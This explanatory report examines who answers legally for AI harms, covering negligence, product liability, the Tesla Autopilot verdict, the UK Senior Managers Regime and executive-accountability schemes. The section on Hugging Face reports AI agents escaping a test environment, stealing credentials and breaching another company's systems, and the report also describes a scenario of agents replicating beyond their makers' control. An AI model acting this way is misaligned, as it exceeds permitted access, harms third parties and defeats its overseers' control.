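A defendant is negligent if they failed to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is reasonable if its burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a test with paired applications, identical except for the year of leave, costs the vendor $50,000. Without the test, there is a 5% chance of wrongful refusals that cost applicants $4 million, an expected loss of $200,000. The test costs less than that, so skipping it is negligent.

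The probability of harm (P) may be unknown for a new kind of AI system. Courts then tend to look at what other companies do, which is hard to judge while practice is changing. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that care that seems reasonable now may look negligent once the industry has settled on standards. The vendor's lawyers might worry more about this than about any current rule.

Product liability asks whether the product was defective. In its strict form the claimant does not have to show that anybody was careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write a new Product Liability Directive into national law, and it will cover products that companies put on the market after that date. The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems. It also deals with several of the obstacles described earlier:

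- Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- A court can also presume a defect when the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that a defect is likely.
- A company remains liable for defects that arise after the sale through updates under its control, and a court can take account of a product's ability to go on learning.
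- If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them.

Under these rules, Matthias's lift manufacturer would find it harder to argue that the machine had changed since leaving the factory. The executive who missed his meeting would still get nothing, because the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. Purely financial loss and discrimination do not count on their own, so the loan applicant would have to rely on anti-discrimination or data protection law. The European Commission proposed a companion directive to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

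In the United States, claimants must first establish that an AI system is a product, because strict liability generally does not apply to services or to the expression of ideas. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) discusses *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother alleged that a chatbot had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve product liability cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and caused psychological harm, for instance by reinforcing delusions.

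Agency law can make one party responsible for what another does on its behalf. An employer, for example, answers for what an employee does in the course of the job. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask in the same way whether a company authorised what its AI system did. This test usually makes the deployer responsible, but a case against Workday, which sells personnel software, shows that it can also make the vendor responsible. Job applicants claimed that Workday's screening tool discriminated against them, and a court let the claims go ahead on the theory that the tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. Under that theory, the vendor could be directly liable to people it had never dealt with. The court has not ruled that Workday discriminated, but a vendor that does the initial screening of loan applicants for many banks might reasonably worry about similar claims.

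### When the defendant blames the software or the user

Air Canada refused to honour a discount that its chatbot had promised a passenger, and argued that the bot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In 2024 a Canadian tribunal sided with the passenger, ruling that the airline was as responsible for its chatbot as for the rest of its website. *AI and Liability*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), recounts this case and a German ruling of June 2026 that held Google liable for the AI summaries above its search results. Google had argued that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both points and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

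Schneier thinks the ruling, if it survives, could be devastating for Google's search summaries. He cites tests in which about 10% of summaries contained mistakes, and calculates from Google's five trillion searches a year that it publishes 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary. Most mistakes also harm nobody. But even a much lower rate could leave a company facing more claims than it can settle one by one.

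Google built the system and also ran it, so the German court did not have to choose between a developer and a deployer. The tribunal in the Air Canada case heard a claim against only the deployer. Neither case is much help in dividing responsibility for a lending product that has passed through three companies.

California has written the same idea into law. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under its central rule, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), defendants cannot plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the way of avoiding responsibility that Medsker and Virmani described.

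AB 316 removes only one defence, that the AI acted independently, so a plaintiff must still show that the defendant broke a law. Defendants can also still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party was partly at fault. In a Californian version of the loan case, the bank and the vendor could still blame each other, but neither could argue that the model acted independently.

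In August 2025 a Miami jury had to divide fault between Tesla and a driver who had been using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. In 2019 the driver dropped his phone on a Florida road and reached down for it while Autopilot was steering. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that Tesla's marketing encouraged them to trust the system too much. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame.

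The jury put two thirds of the fault on the driver and one third on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. If an appeal court struck out only the punitive damages, Tesla would owe less than a fifth of the roughly $243 million total.

The driver, who had admittedly taken his eyes off the road, got most of the blame, but his fault did not clear the company that had designed the system around an attentive driver. This only partly fits Elish's moral crumple zone, which would predict that the driver absorbs the blame and the manufacturer escapes. This jury's percentages do not bind other juries, which might divide responsibility differently on the same facts. Legislators have given users like this driver little advance guidance. The EU's AI Act does not count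 someone who uses a system privately as a deployer, so the duties in Article 26 would not apply to him.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Autopilot was doing roughly what Tesla had built it to do. In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had left their test environment and hacked another company (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment*, 2026). The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers.

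The nonprofit law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), not Hugging Face, sued OpenAI on 29 September. According to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), the complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part, stole credentials and reached parts of Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which prohibits accessing a system "knowingly and without permission" or causing someone else to do so. AB 316 prevents OpenAI from arguing in its defence that the agents acted on their own, and the complaint adds that OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so there is no other company to blame. But the plaintiff still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the complaint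 alleges actual knowledge or wilful blindness by OpenAI's employees or officers, because the company had switched off the agents' cyber guardrails and given them tasks they could not solve as intended.

This resembles Thompson's argument that ignorance is no excuse for an official who arranged not to know. But removing a guardrail is normal in a security test, so it is hard to show that staff who did so deliberately avoided learning about this particular danger. Merely failing to think of it might be negligence but would probably not count as knowledge.

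LASST also sues under California's law against unfair business practices, and says it was injured because it had to divert staff and money to the incident. It asks for an injunction, a court order that would forbid OpenAI from doing this again, rather than compensation. A win would therefore do little to establish how much a developer owes when its agents damage someone's business. LASST's founder told Lotz he hopes an injunction would lead the whole industry to change how it develops AI.

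### Whether existing US law reaches autonomous agents

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, likewise argues that existing liability laws work better than new regulation. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays legal experts' doubts reported by Bloomberg. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts on its own. Courts also haven't settled whether the model's developer or the business running the agent would be to blame. University of Houston law professor Gabriel Weil thinks an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable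 under current law".

Existing law clearly applies to some agents. In March 2026 a federal court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity AI's shopping agent, which had been logging into people's Amazon accounts at their request. The court found that the customers' permission was not enough without Amazon's. Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The case was relatively easy in one respect, because the agent was doing what Perplexity had designed it to do. Weil is concerned with agents that do something nobody asked for.

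Bessent could answer that negligence does not require intent. A developer that tests hacking agents without secure containment has arguably failed to take reasonable care. Yet American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, and much of the harm a rogue agent is likely to cause (a week of clean-up, lost customers, stolen data) is financial. The two sides are partly talking about different harms. A plaintiff can use familiar laws if an agent injures someone, but may have to persuade a court to extend a law if the agent breaks into a company's computers and nobody intended it to. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) sees essential gaps in liability for agents, particularly for model developers.

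*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Harvard researchers to draw on medieval English law on animals. Their scheme sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether somebody can answer for them.

| | Someone answers for it | Nobody clearly answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot. The owner corrects mistakes and compensates people. | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied. The law largely tolerates it. |
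| High risk | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients. The owner is liable and faces closer regulation. | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents after their makers have lost control. |

New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could take a cut of workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall had written those answers, but the city had chosen to offer the chatbot and could withdraw it.

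The Hugging Face intrusion fits the pit bull scenario better than the wolf scenario, though Farrar presents it as a version of the latter. The agents had escaped OpenAI's control, but their owner was easy to identify because OpenAI had created them, was running them at the time and later disclosed what they had done. In a true wolf scenario, the injured company would have nobody to sue, so a rule dividing liability between developers and deployers would not help it.

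### How large a penalty has to be

Even when the law identifies the right company, the company may not pay enough to change its behaviour. Suppose a vendor's carelessness causes $10 million of harm, and regulators or plaintiffs catch one such case in four. If the vendor only has to make good the harm when caught, carelessness costs it $2.5 million on average. To make the average cost equal to the harm, the penalty has to be the harm H divided by the chance of being caught p:

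D = H / p = $10 million / 0.25 = $40 million

This reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s, and it is one justification for punitive damages. The reasoning fails if the company cannot pay. A vendor with $15 million can lose at most $15 million, so its average cost cannot exceed a quarter of that, or $3.75 million.

| Penalty when caught | Average cost to a company that can pay in full | Average cost to a company with $15 million |
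|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| $40 million | $10 million | $3.75 million |
| $100 million | $25 million | $3.75 million |

If $6 million of testing would have prevented the harm, the testing is worth doing, since it costs less than the $10 million it saves. A rich company facing a $40 million penalty would pay for it, but the small vendor would not, because $6 million is more than $3.75 million. Raising the fine to $100 million would not change the vendor's decision. Economists call a company like this vendor judgment-proof.

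Catching more cases does strengthen deterrence. With $15 million at stake, the average cost reaches $10 million once regulators catch two cases in three. Incident-reporting laws such as California's SB 53 could therefore help even without raising fines. Personal penalties for executives offer another way to deter violations when the company can't pay.

Insurance can also help, though only under certain conditions. Suppose the vendor has a 10% chance each year of causing the $10 million harm, and a precaution costing $600,000 a year would cut this to 2%. The precaution is worthwhile, because it prevents $800,000 of expected harm. An insurer that covers the full $40 million penalty and charges exactly its expected payout would calculate as follows:

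- Without the precaution, the premium is 0.10 × 0.25 × $40 million = $1 million a year.
- With the precaution, it is 0.02 × 0.25 × $40 million = $200,000 a year.

The insured vendor saves $800,000 in premiums by spending $600,000, so it takes the precaution. Without insurance, its expected loss is 0.10 × 0.25 × $15 million = $375,000 a year. The precaution would reduce that to $75,000, but it would not be worth spending $600,000 to save $300,000. The vendor will not buy the policy voluntarily, because insurance and the precaution together cost $800,000 a year, more than twice what it expects to lose with neither. A legislator who wants insurance to deter carelessness by small companies therefore has to make it compulsory.

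The insurer must also be able to see whether the vendor took the precaution. If it charges everybody the same premium, the vendor has less reason to be careful than it had with no insurance. Insurers can inspect a sprinkler system fairly easily, but they have much less experience judging whether a company has tested an AI model well.

Some places, including California, do not let companies insure against punitive damages. If the policy covers only the $10 million in compensation, the vendor could still lose its own $15 million to the other $30 million in punitive damages. The precaution would then save it $500,000, made up of $200,000 in premiums and $300,000 in expected penalties, so the vendor again doesn't take the precaution.

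All these calculations assume that the company compares costs carefully and knows its chance of getting caught, but a start-up racing to release a product may do neither. They also assume that each vendor's losses are independent. If forty banks use products built on the same model, one fault could produce claims from all forty in the same month, and an insurer that had priced each policy separately might become insolvent.

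### Whether developers or deployers should carry more

The argument for placing more of the burden on developers is that they are better placed to fix problems. If a vendor can correct its product for $400,000, and forty banks would each spend $50,000 working around the fault, correcting it once saves $1.6 million. The banks may also be unable to find the fault, because many firms in the Bank of England's survey only partly understood the technology. The developer of the underlying model can remove a weakness from every product built on it.

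Two proposals in Congress would make developers liable, according to Stanciuc, but they use different standards. Under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a developer would be liable if it had not reasonably restricted its models' ability to hack. Under a stricter draft from Representative Lori Trahan, a developer would be liable for harm however careful it had been.

The choice of standard matters most for harm that no reasonable precaution prevents. Suppose a developer has done every sensible test, and its agent still causes $3 million of harm a year while earning $2 million in profit. Under a standard of reasonable care, the developer owes nothing and keeps selling the agent. Under Trahan's standard, it pays the $3 million and loses money, so it withdraws the agent or finds a better way to control it. Supporters of the stricter rule regard this as its main advantage. A critic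 would reply that the agent's users may gain much more than the developer's $2 million, and that they lose those gains if the agent is withdrawn.

Schneier argues that responsibility should fall mainly on deployers because an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it, so a company should answer for it as it would for a human employee. If replacing staff with software also removed liability, companies would have a reason to replace people even where the software was worse. Deployers also know the setting, whereas the model's developer does not know that the bank serves many parents on leave or that nobody reads red cases. The applicant can also find her bank more easily than the vendor, whose name she may never learn.

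Making one party answer for every claim weakens the other's reason to be careful. A bank would have little reason to check an AI system's refusals if it could pass every claim to the developer. If customers bore every claim instead, the developer would have little reason to warn them about weaknesses, especially if the warning might lose it the sale. Much also depends on the size of the companies. OpenAI can pay for a mistake that would bankrupt a small clinic using its model, while a major bank may be far richer than the start-up that sold it a scoring tool.

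International conventions from the 1960s make the operator of a nuclear plant, whose role resembles an AI deployer's, liable for nearly all damage from an accident, whoever was at fault. They generally shield the companies that supplied the reactor. The operator must carry insurance or other financial cover. This makes it clear whom victims can sue and what the insurer is covering. In exchange, the conventions let states limit the total amount, so a severe accident can leave victims or taxpayers to bear the remaining losses. The model suits an industry with a few large, licensed operators, but it would suit AI less well because anyone with a laptop can deploy an agent.

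The EU's product liability rules let the injured person choose whom to sue, and the companies divide the liability among themselves afterwards. In the Tesla case, Florida law made each party liable only for its own share, so the driver was responsible for two thirds of the $129 million in compensation. Under a rule like the EU's, the victims could have collected the whole amount from Tesla, which would then have had to recover the driver's share from him. Few drivers have $86 million, so in practice Tesla would have paid for his fault as well as its own. That seems hard on Tesla, but under the Florida rule the victims, who were standing beside a parked car, bear the shortfall instead.

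## Naming an executive who answers

When a bank is fined over a lending product, its shareholders pay, and the executive who bought the product may already have left with her bonus. Some industries therefore name a senior person in advance to answer for each area of the business. Britain's financial regulators run one of the most detailed such schemes and have already used it against an executive whose bank's new technology failed.

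### The UK Senior Managers Regime

The Senior Managers Regime is a response to the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that top bankers had avoided responsibility by pleading ignorance of what went on beneath them, or by pointing to collective decisions. The regime began with banks in 2016 and covered most of the financial sector by the end of 2019. The FCA runs it with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that checks whether banks and insurers are financially sound.

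A firm first has to fill designated roles known as senior management functions, which include the chief executive, chief risk officer and head of operations. Candidates need a regulator's approval, which took a median of 28 days last winter, according to the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026).

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities setting out what she answers for. Banks also keep a map showing how the statements fit together, so that every area has someone responsible for it. The rules list some responsibilities that a firm must assign to somebody. According to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), the main test for choosing that person is whether she is the most senior employee or officer managing the area. A bank therefore can't shield its executives by naming a junior employee.

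The regulators can act against a senior manager on two grounds, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in an article on AI and individual accountability. She may have failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop a breach of the rules in her area. Or she may have broken a conduct rule herself, such as the one requiring reasonable steps to keep her part of the business under effective control. On the first ground, the regulator has to prove three things:

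| What the regulator must prove | How it might do so in the loan case |
|---|---|
| The firm broke a regulatory requirement | The bank's refusals of parents returning from leave breached the FCA's consumer rules |
| The manager was responsible for the activity | Her statement of responsibilities covers consumer lending |
| She did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take | She approved the product without asking for test results |

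Parliament originally required the manager to prove that she had taken reasonable steps, much as a shopkeeper must under the Food Safety Act. The government dropped that rule before any manager had faced a case under it. The regulator therefore has to reconstruct what the manager failed to do, often from her own firm's records.

The regulators are supposed to judge the manager's steps by what she could have known and done at the time. The PRA also considers how long she had been in the job and how much time she had to act. An executive who took over consumer lending a week before the complaints began would have a much better defence than one who had run it for three years.

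The penalties include public censure, suspension, a ban from senior roles and a fine with no fixed upper limit. FCA rules forbid the firm from paying the executive's fine or buying insurance to cover it, whereas companies can pass losses to one another through indemnities. A separate criminal offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison, covers reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail.

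### The fine over TSB's IT migration

The closest precedent for an AI failure is the failure of an ordinary computer system at the British bank TSB. Over a weekend in April 2018, TSB moved 5.2 million customers from the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. The data arrived safely, but the platform did not work properly. Customers could not get into their accounts online or by phone, and branches had trouble serving them. The bank did not return to normal until December. It paid £32.7 million in redress, and in 2022 the two regulators fined it £48.65 million.

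In April 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. The fine would have been £116,600 without a 30% discount for settling. SABIS, a company in the same Spanish banking group as TSB, had built the platform and was going to run it, with the help of 85 subcontractors. The PRA said Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised SABIS adequately.

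Before the migration, SABIS confirmed in writing that it was ready. It relied on letters from important subcontractors, several of which only described what the subcontractors expected to achieve. The PRA thought Abarca should have questioned whether this was enough. It also criticised him for not making sure that TSB reassessed SABIS's abilities as the project changed, although the timetable had already slipped once.

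The executive who bought the lending product also depends on a chain of suppliers. After the TSB case, she would be unwise to rely on a letter from the vendor saying it expects the product to treat applicants fairly. She should ask for results, for example from paired test applications, and ask again when the vendor replaces the underlying model.

Abarca's case shows that relying on a supplier's assurances is no defence, but it gives little guidance if she asked for all of this and an error still survived careful testing. Everyone at TSB could see by Monday morning that the platform had failed, and the bank knew what a working platform should do. A lending product, by contrast, can run smoothly for months while wrongly refusing a few people a day.

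Penalties can also fall unevenly. Abarca's fine was about one six-hundredth of the bank's, yet he was the only individual the regulators fined over the migration.

### How the regime applies to AI

The regulators told the House of Commons Treasury Committee's inquiry that they do not think firms need a dedicated senior manager for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects them to focus on the head of operations, who normally answers for technology, and the chief risk officer. But an executive in charge of lending also answers for how the bank treats loan applicants, whatever tools her staff use. Addleshaw Goddard thinks she is unlikely to avoid blame by pointing to the people responsible for IT and risk.

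Making executives answer for AI in the areas they manage is sensible, because a "head of AI" at a large bank would otherwise answer for loans, insurance claims and complaints without managing any of them. The drawback is that when several executives answer for the same AI system, they face the volunteer's dilemma, in which each may leave a problem for another to deal with. A bank could avoid this by writing in one executive's statement of responsibilities that she answers for the monthly pattern of refusals.

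Reasonable steps are harder to define. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard imagines a senior manager who approves an AI tool that tested well in a pilot. Advisers warned her that it would sometimes behave unexpectedly, for reasons nobody could yet fix, and she put imperfect safeguards in place. The tool cuts the time needed to reach an outcome for a customer from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the outcome is the same as before. In the other 5% the tool fails badly and customers suffer serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that she is not personally culpable, but considers the point arguable under the current rules.

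The answer probably depends on facts the example doesn't give. If the failures were scattered at random, testing might not have helped her prevent them. If they fell mostly on parents returning from leave, a fairly simple test would have revealed the pattern, and she could have sent those cases to an analyst.

Her duty covers breaches that continue as well as those that occur, so she might be blameless for approving the tool and still be at fault for leaving it running. At 2,000 decisions a day, a 5% failure rate produces 100 bad outcomes daily. A manager who reviews the results every week can catch the problem after 700 bad outcomes, while one who waits for a quarterly report may not learn of it until after about 9,000.

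In January 2026, the Treasury Committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of that year on how much assurance senior managers need when AI could harm customers. The committee had heard that some managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools, and that fear of personal liability might be holding back the use of AI.

Six months later, *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) reported on a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA had launched. Its section on senior managers, which Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) summarises, credits the regime with discouraging firms from treating penalties as another business cost. None of the respondents wanted a different model of accountability. But Mills saw the regime coming under strain as AI systems become more autonomous. When a system acts within set limits and people only monitor it, it may be clear who is accountable, but that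 person may find it hard to exercise control or to prove that she did. In some cases the FCA might be unable to identify anyone who had meaningful control.

Mills recommended clarifying the rules instead of adding new ones. CMS's *The Mills Review*, a law firm's summary, describes the meaning of "reasonable steps" as unsettled. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the FCA will also review which activities it regulates. That could matter more than any definition of "reasonable steps", because the vendor and the model developer are usually outside the regime. Regulators could examine what TSB's chief information officer had asked SABIS. In the loan case they could question the bank's executive, but nobody at the vendor would have a statement of responsibilities.

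On 19 October 2026 the FCA published its guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practices. It covers consumer protection, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to a Latham & Watkins briefing in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The briefing advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples and be ready to show evidence. But David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the publication does little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

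In November the FCA followed it with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on systems that act for firms or their customers. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) highlights the reminder that a firm's obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. So the FCA met the committee's deadline and confirmed who is accountable. But managers may still have to work out how much testing is enough from examples and from cases like Abarca's.

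The executive who answers for AI decisions may not have long to prepare. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA has found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies, and that lawyers expect tougher supervision and enforcement.

### The 2026 reforms

Meanwhile the regulators have been making the regime lighter. The changes that took effect in April and July 2026 mainly cut paperwork, and none of them is specific to AI. One could still affect an AI investigation, because it gives firms up to six months to tell the regulators that a senior manager's responsibilities have changed. If the responsibilities changed several times, firms need to send only the latest version.

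Suppose the bank moves responsibility for the lending product from its head of operations to its head of lending in February, and then to a new head of digital services in June. In August the regulator might learn only about the head of digital services. The bank still has to keep the earlier statements, but investigators would have to ask for them to establish who was responsible when the refusals began.

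A bill that entered the House of Lords in May 2026 would go further. According to Simmons & Simmons, it would remove statements of responsibilities from the statute and let the regulators decide when to require them. It would also let firms notify the regulators of some senior appointments instead of seeking approval. The FCA has proposed using this route for some roles, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that unsuitable people could be appointed as a result.

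Approval lets the regulator ask, before anything goes wrong, whether a candidate understands the systems she will answer for. That conversation may be more useful than a fine five years later when the post controls a large AI system, but it may be of very little use for a routine post, and the PRA's staff could spend the time elsewhere.

### Evidence that the regime changes behaviour

Most people who work with the regime think it has improved conduct. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it was having a positive effect on how individuals behaved. The FCA reported that respondents to a joint 2023 discussion paper broadly agreed that the regime is effective.

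Firms gave these opinions to their own regulator, so they may be too favourable. Better evidence is hard to get because the regime took effect at almost every British bank on the same day, leaving no comparable group without it, and other reforms after the crisis were changing banks' behaviour at the same time.

Enforcement has been rare. The consultancy Bovill obtained figures in 2021 showing that the FCA had opened 34 investigations into senior managers since 2016, and that only one had led to a penalty. The regulators had fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Other cases have followed, including Abarca's, but not many for a regime that covers tens of thousands of firms.

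A small number of cases could mean that managers behave well because they might have to answer for their areas, or that it is hard to prove they didn't take reasonable steps. The fines alone are unlikely to deter anyone. Suppose an executive will earn a £50,000 bonus if the lending product launches on time, and skipping the tests gives her a 10% chance of a fine like Abarca's. The expected fine is about £8,000, far less than the bonus.

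If a ban cost her five years' pay at £300,000 a year, the same 10% chance would mean an expected loss of £150,000, three times the bonus. Executives may also fear a long investigation, even one that ends without a penalty. The regime's influence therefore probably comes from the threat to careers and from making people write down who does what. That written record would help the loan applicant even if the regulators never opened a case.

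### Aviation: control of the money

The Senior Managers Regime identifies the most senior person in charge of an area, but that person may still have to ask a colleague for money. Aviation regulators addressed this problem by making control of the budget part of the role. In the United States, an airline's safety management system must have an accountable executive who has final authority over the airline's operations and controls the money and staff they need. European rules similarly require an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that the airline can finance all its activities and carry them out in line with the rules.

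If engineers report that checking a suspect part across the fleet will cost $2 million, the accountable executive can't reply that the finance department refused, because she has the authority to spend the money herself. At the bank, the head of lending could ask for £40,000 to test the product on paired applications, and the finance director could refuse because the budget is closed. Under the aviation rule, the head of lending would be the wrong person for the bank to name, because someone else controls the money.

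In practice the accountable executive is usually the chief executive. She is far from the workshop, and the owners judge her on profits, which every inspection reduces. The American rule addresses her distance from the work by requiring the airline to appoint managers who run the safety system day to day and report to her. The pressure to protect profits remains, and airlines depend on inspectors, and on the regulator's power to ground an airline, to limit its effect.

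The rule sets no personal fine for the accountable executive. It is meant to ensure that someone who hears about a danger can act on it. It is hard to tell whether the rule has made flying safer, because American airlines had become very safe long before it took effect for them in 2015. But the rule provides a useful test for any scheme that names an executive, because a company can check in advance whether she has the money to act.

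### Sarbanes-Oxley: signing for the controls

The United States took a different approach after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally sign each annual and quarterly report. They certify that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood and fairly presents the company's finances. They also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud involving management.

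An executive who signs a certificate she knows to be false faces up to $1 million in fines and ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and twenty years if she does so wilfully. But it is difficult to prove that she knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, over a fraud of about $2.7 billion. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

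An executive's signature may also give outsiders less information than legislators hoped. In the summer of 2002 the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of the largest listed companies to certify their accounts under oath. The economist Utpal Bhattacharya and two colleagues compared companies whose executives certified on time with those whose executives did not, and found that investors hardly reacted to the difference. Investors may have already worked out which accounts to doubt.

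Certification may have more effect inside the company, because it forces an executive to ask questions on a schedule. Many executives ask the managers below them to sign similar statements first, so several people have a chance to raise a problem. The bank's executive could certify each quarter that she had reviewed refusal rates for different groups and had told the auditors about any weakness in the product. But accountants have detailed standards for a fair set of accounts, and there is much less agreement on what makes a lending model fair, so she could sign in good faith without establishing much about the model's fairness.

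Another part of the act is easier to apply to AI. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and the finance chief can lose their bonuses from the period, and courts have held that this applies even if someone else committed the misconduct. A bank could likewise take back an executive's bonus for launching a product if it later had to compensate applicants whom the product wrongly refused. Nobody would have to prove what the executive knew, and she would lose only money that the faulty product had helped her earn.

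### United States v. Park: punishment without proof of intent

American food law goes further by allowing courts to convict an executive of a crime she neither intended nor knew about. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees and 16 warehouses. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found rats in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse the following year. After the FDA wrote to Park about Baltimore, he consulted the company's head of legal affairs, who told him that the Baltimore manager was investigating and would correct the problem. Inspectors returned in March 1972 and found that conditions had improved but there were still signs of rodents.

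A jury convicted Park, and the court fined him $250. He argued that he had delegated sanitation to people he had reason to trust. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction 6–3. The prosecution had to show only that his position gave him the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he had failed to do so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. But earlier violations at the company's Philadelphia warehouse had already given him notice that his system of delegation was not working.

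The penalties can be heavier than Park's. After a 2010 salmonella outbreak, two executives of an Iowa egg company pleaded guilty under the same doctrine, without admitting they had known the eggs were contaminated. Each received three months in prison, and an appeal court upheld the sentences in 2016.

Under a Park-style lending law, a manager could not avoid liability by not asking about parental leave. Critics object to giving someone a criminal record when they did nothing deliberately wrong, and the objection is stronger when sentences are longer. The offence also has to be clear. Everyone agrees that food warehouses should not have rats, but a red signal may reflect either a mistake or a sound judgement about risk. Park's rule would therefore suit a definite duty, such as testing a product before launch, better than a general duty not to refuse loans wrongly.

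| Scheme | Power that must go with the role | What an authority has to prove | Possible consequence for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Seniority in the area | Failure to take reasonable steps | Fine, suspension or ban |
| Aviation | Control of operations, money and staff | No test of personal fault in the rule itself | No personal fine in the rule itself |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | None beyond the office | For a crime, that she knew the certificate was false | Prison, fine, loss of bonus |
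| Park doctrine | Authority to prevent or correct the violation | That she had this authority and the violation occurred | Fine or prison |

### Named executives at AI companies

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have mostly adopted none of these designs. Their main public statements on the subject are their safety frameworks, which explain how the companies identify and limit severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), published by the nonprofit SaferAI in December 2025, scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

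Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each got 25% for mentioning a similar role, and only Anthropic, with 75%, described one in any detail. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

The same companies did much better at describing how they decide whether to release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. So an outsider can often learn what steps a company will follow, but not which senior person would have to object if colleagues wanted to skip one. Many of the commitments also use phrases such as "as appropriate", which would make it hard to show that anyone had broken them.

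These scores measure documents, so a company may have a strong risk officer whom its framework never mentions, or a weak one described at length. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and that scoring involves judgement. Still, a role that appears in no public document does little to help a regulator or journalist work out whom to question.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to train or release models and oversees how the company carries out its policy, "including the allocation of sufficient resources". Of the roles in the twelve frameworks, this one is closest to aviation's accountable executive, because the person named also oversees resources. Under the policy that SaferAI assessed, the officer also receives reports of possible violations and must tell the board promptly about those that pose a material risk.

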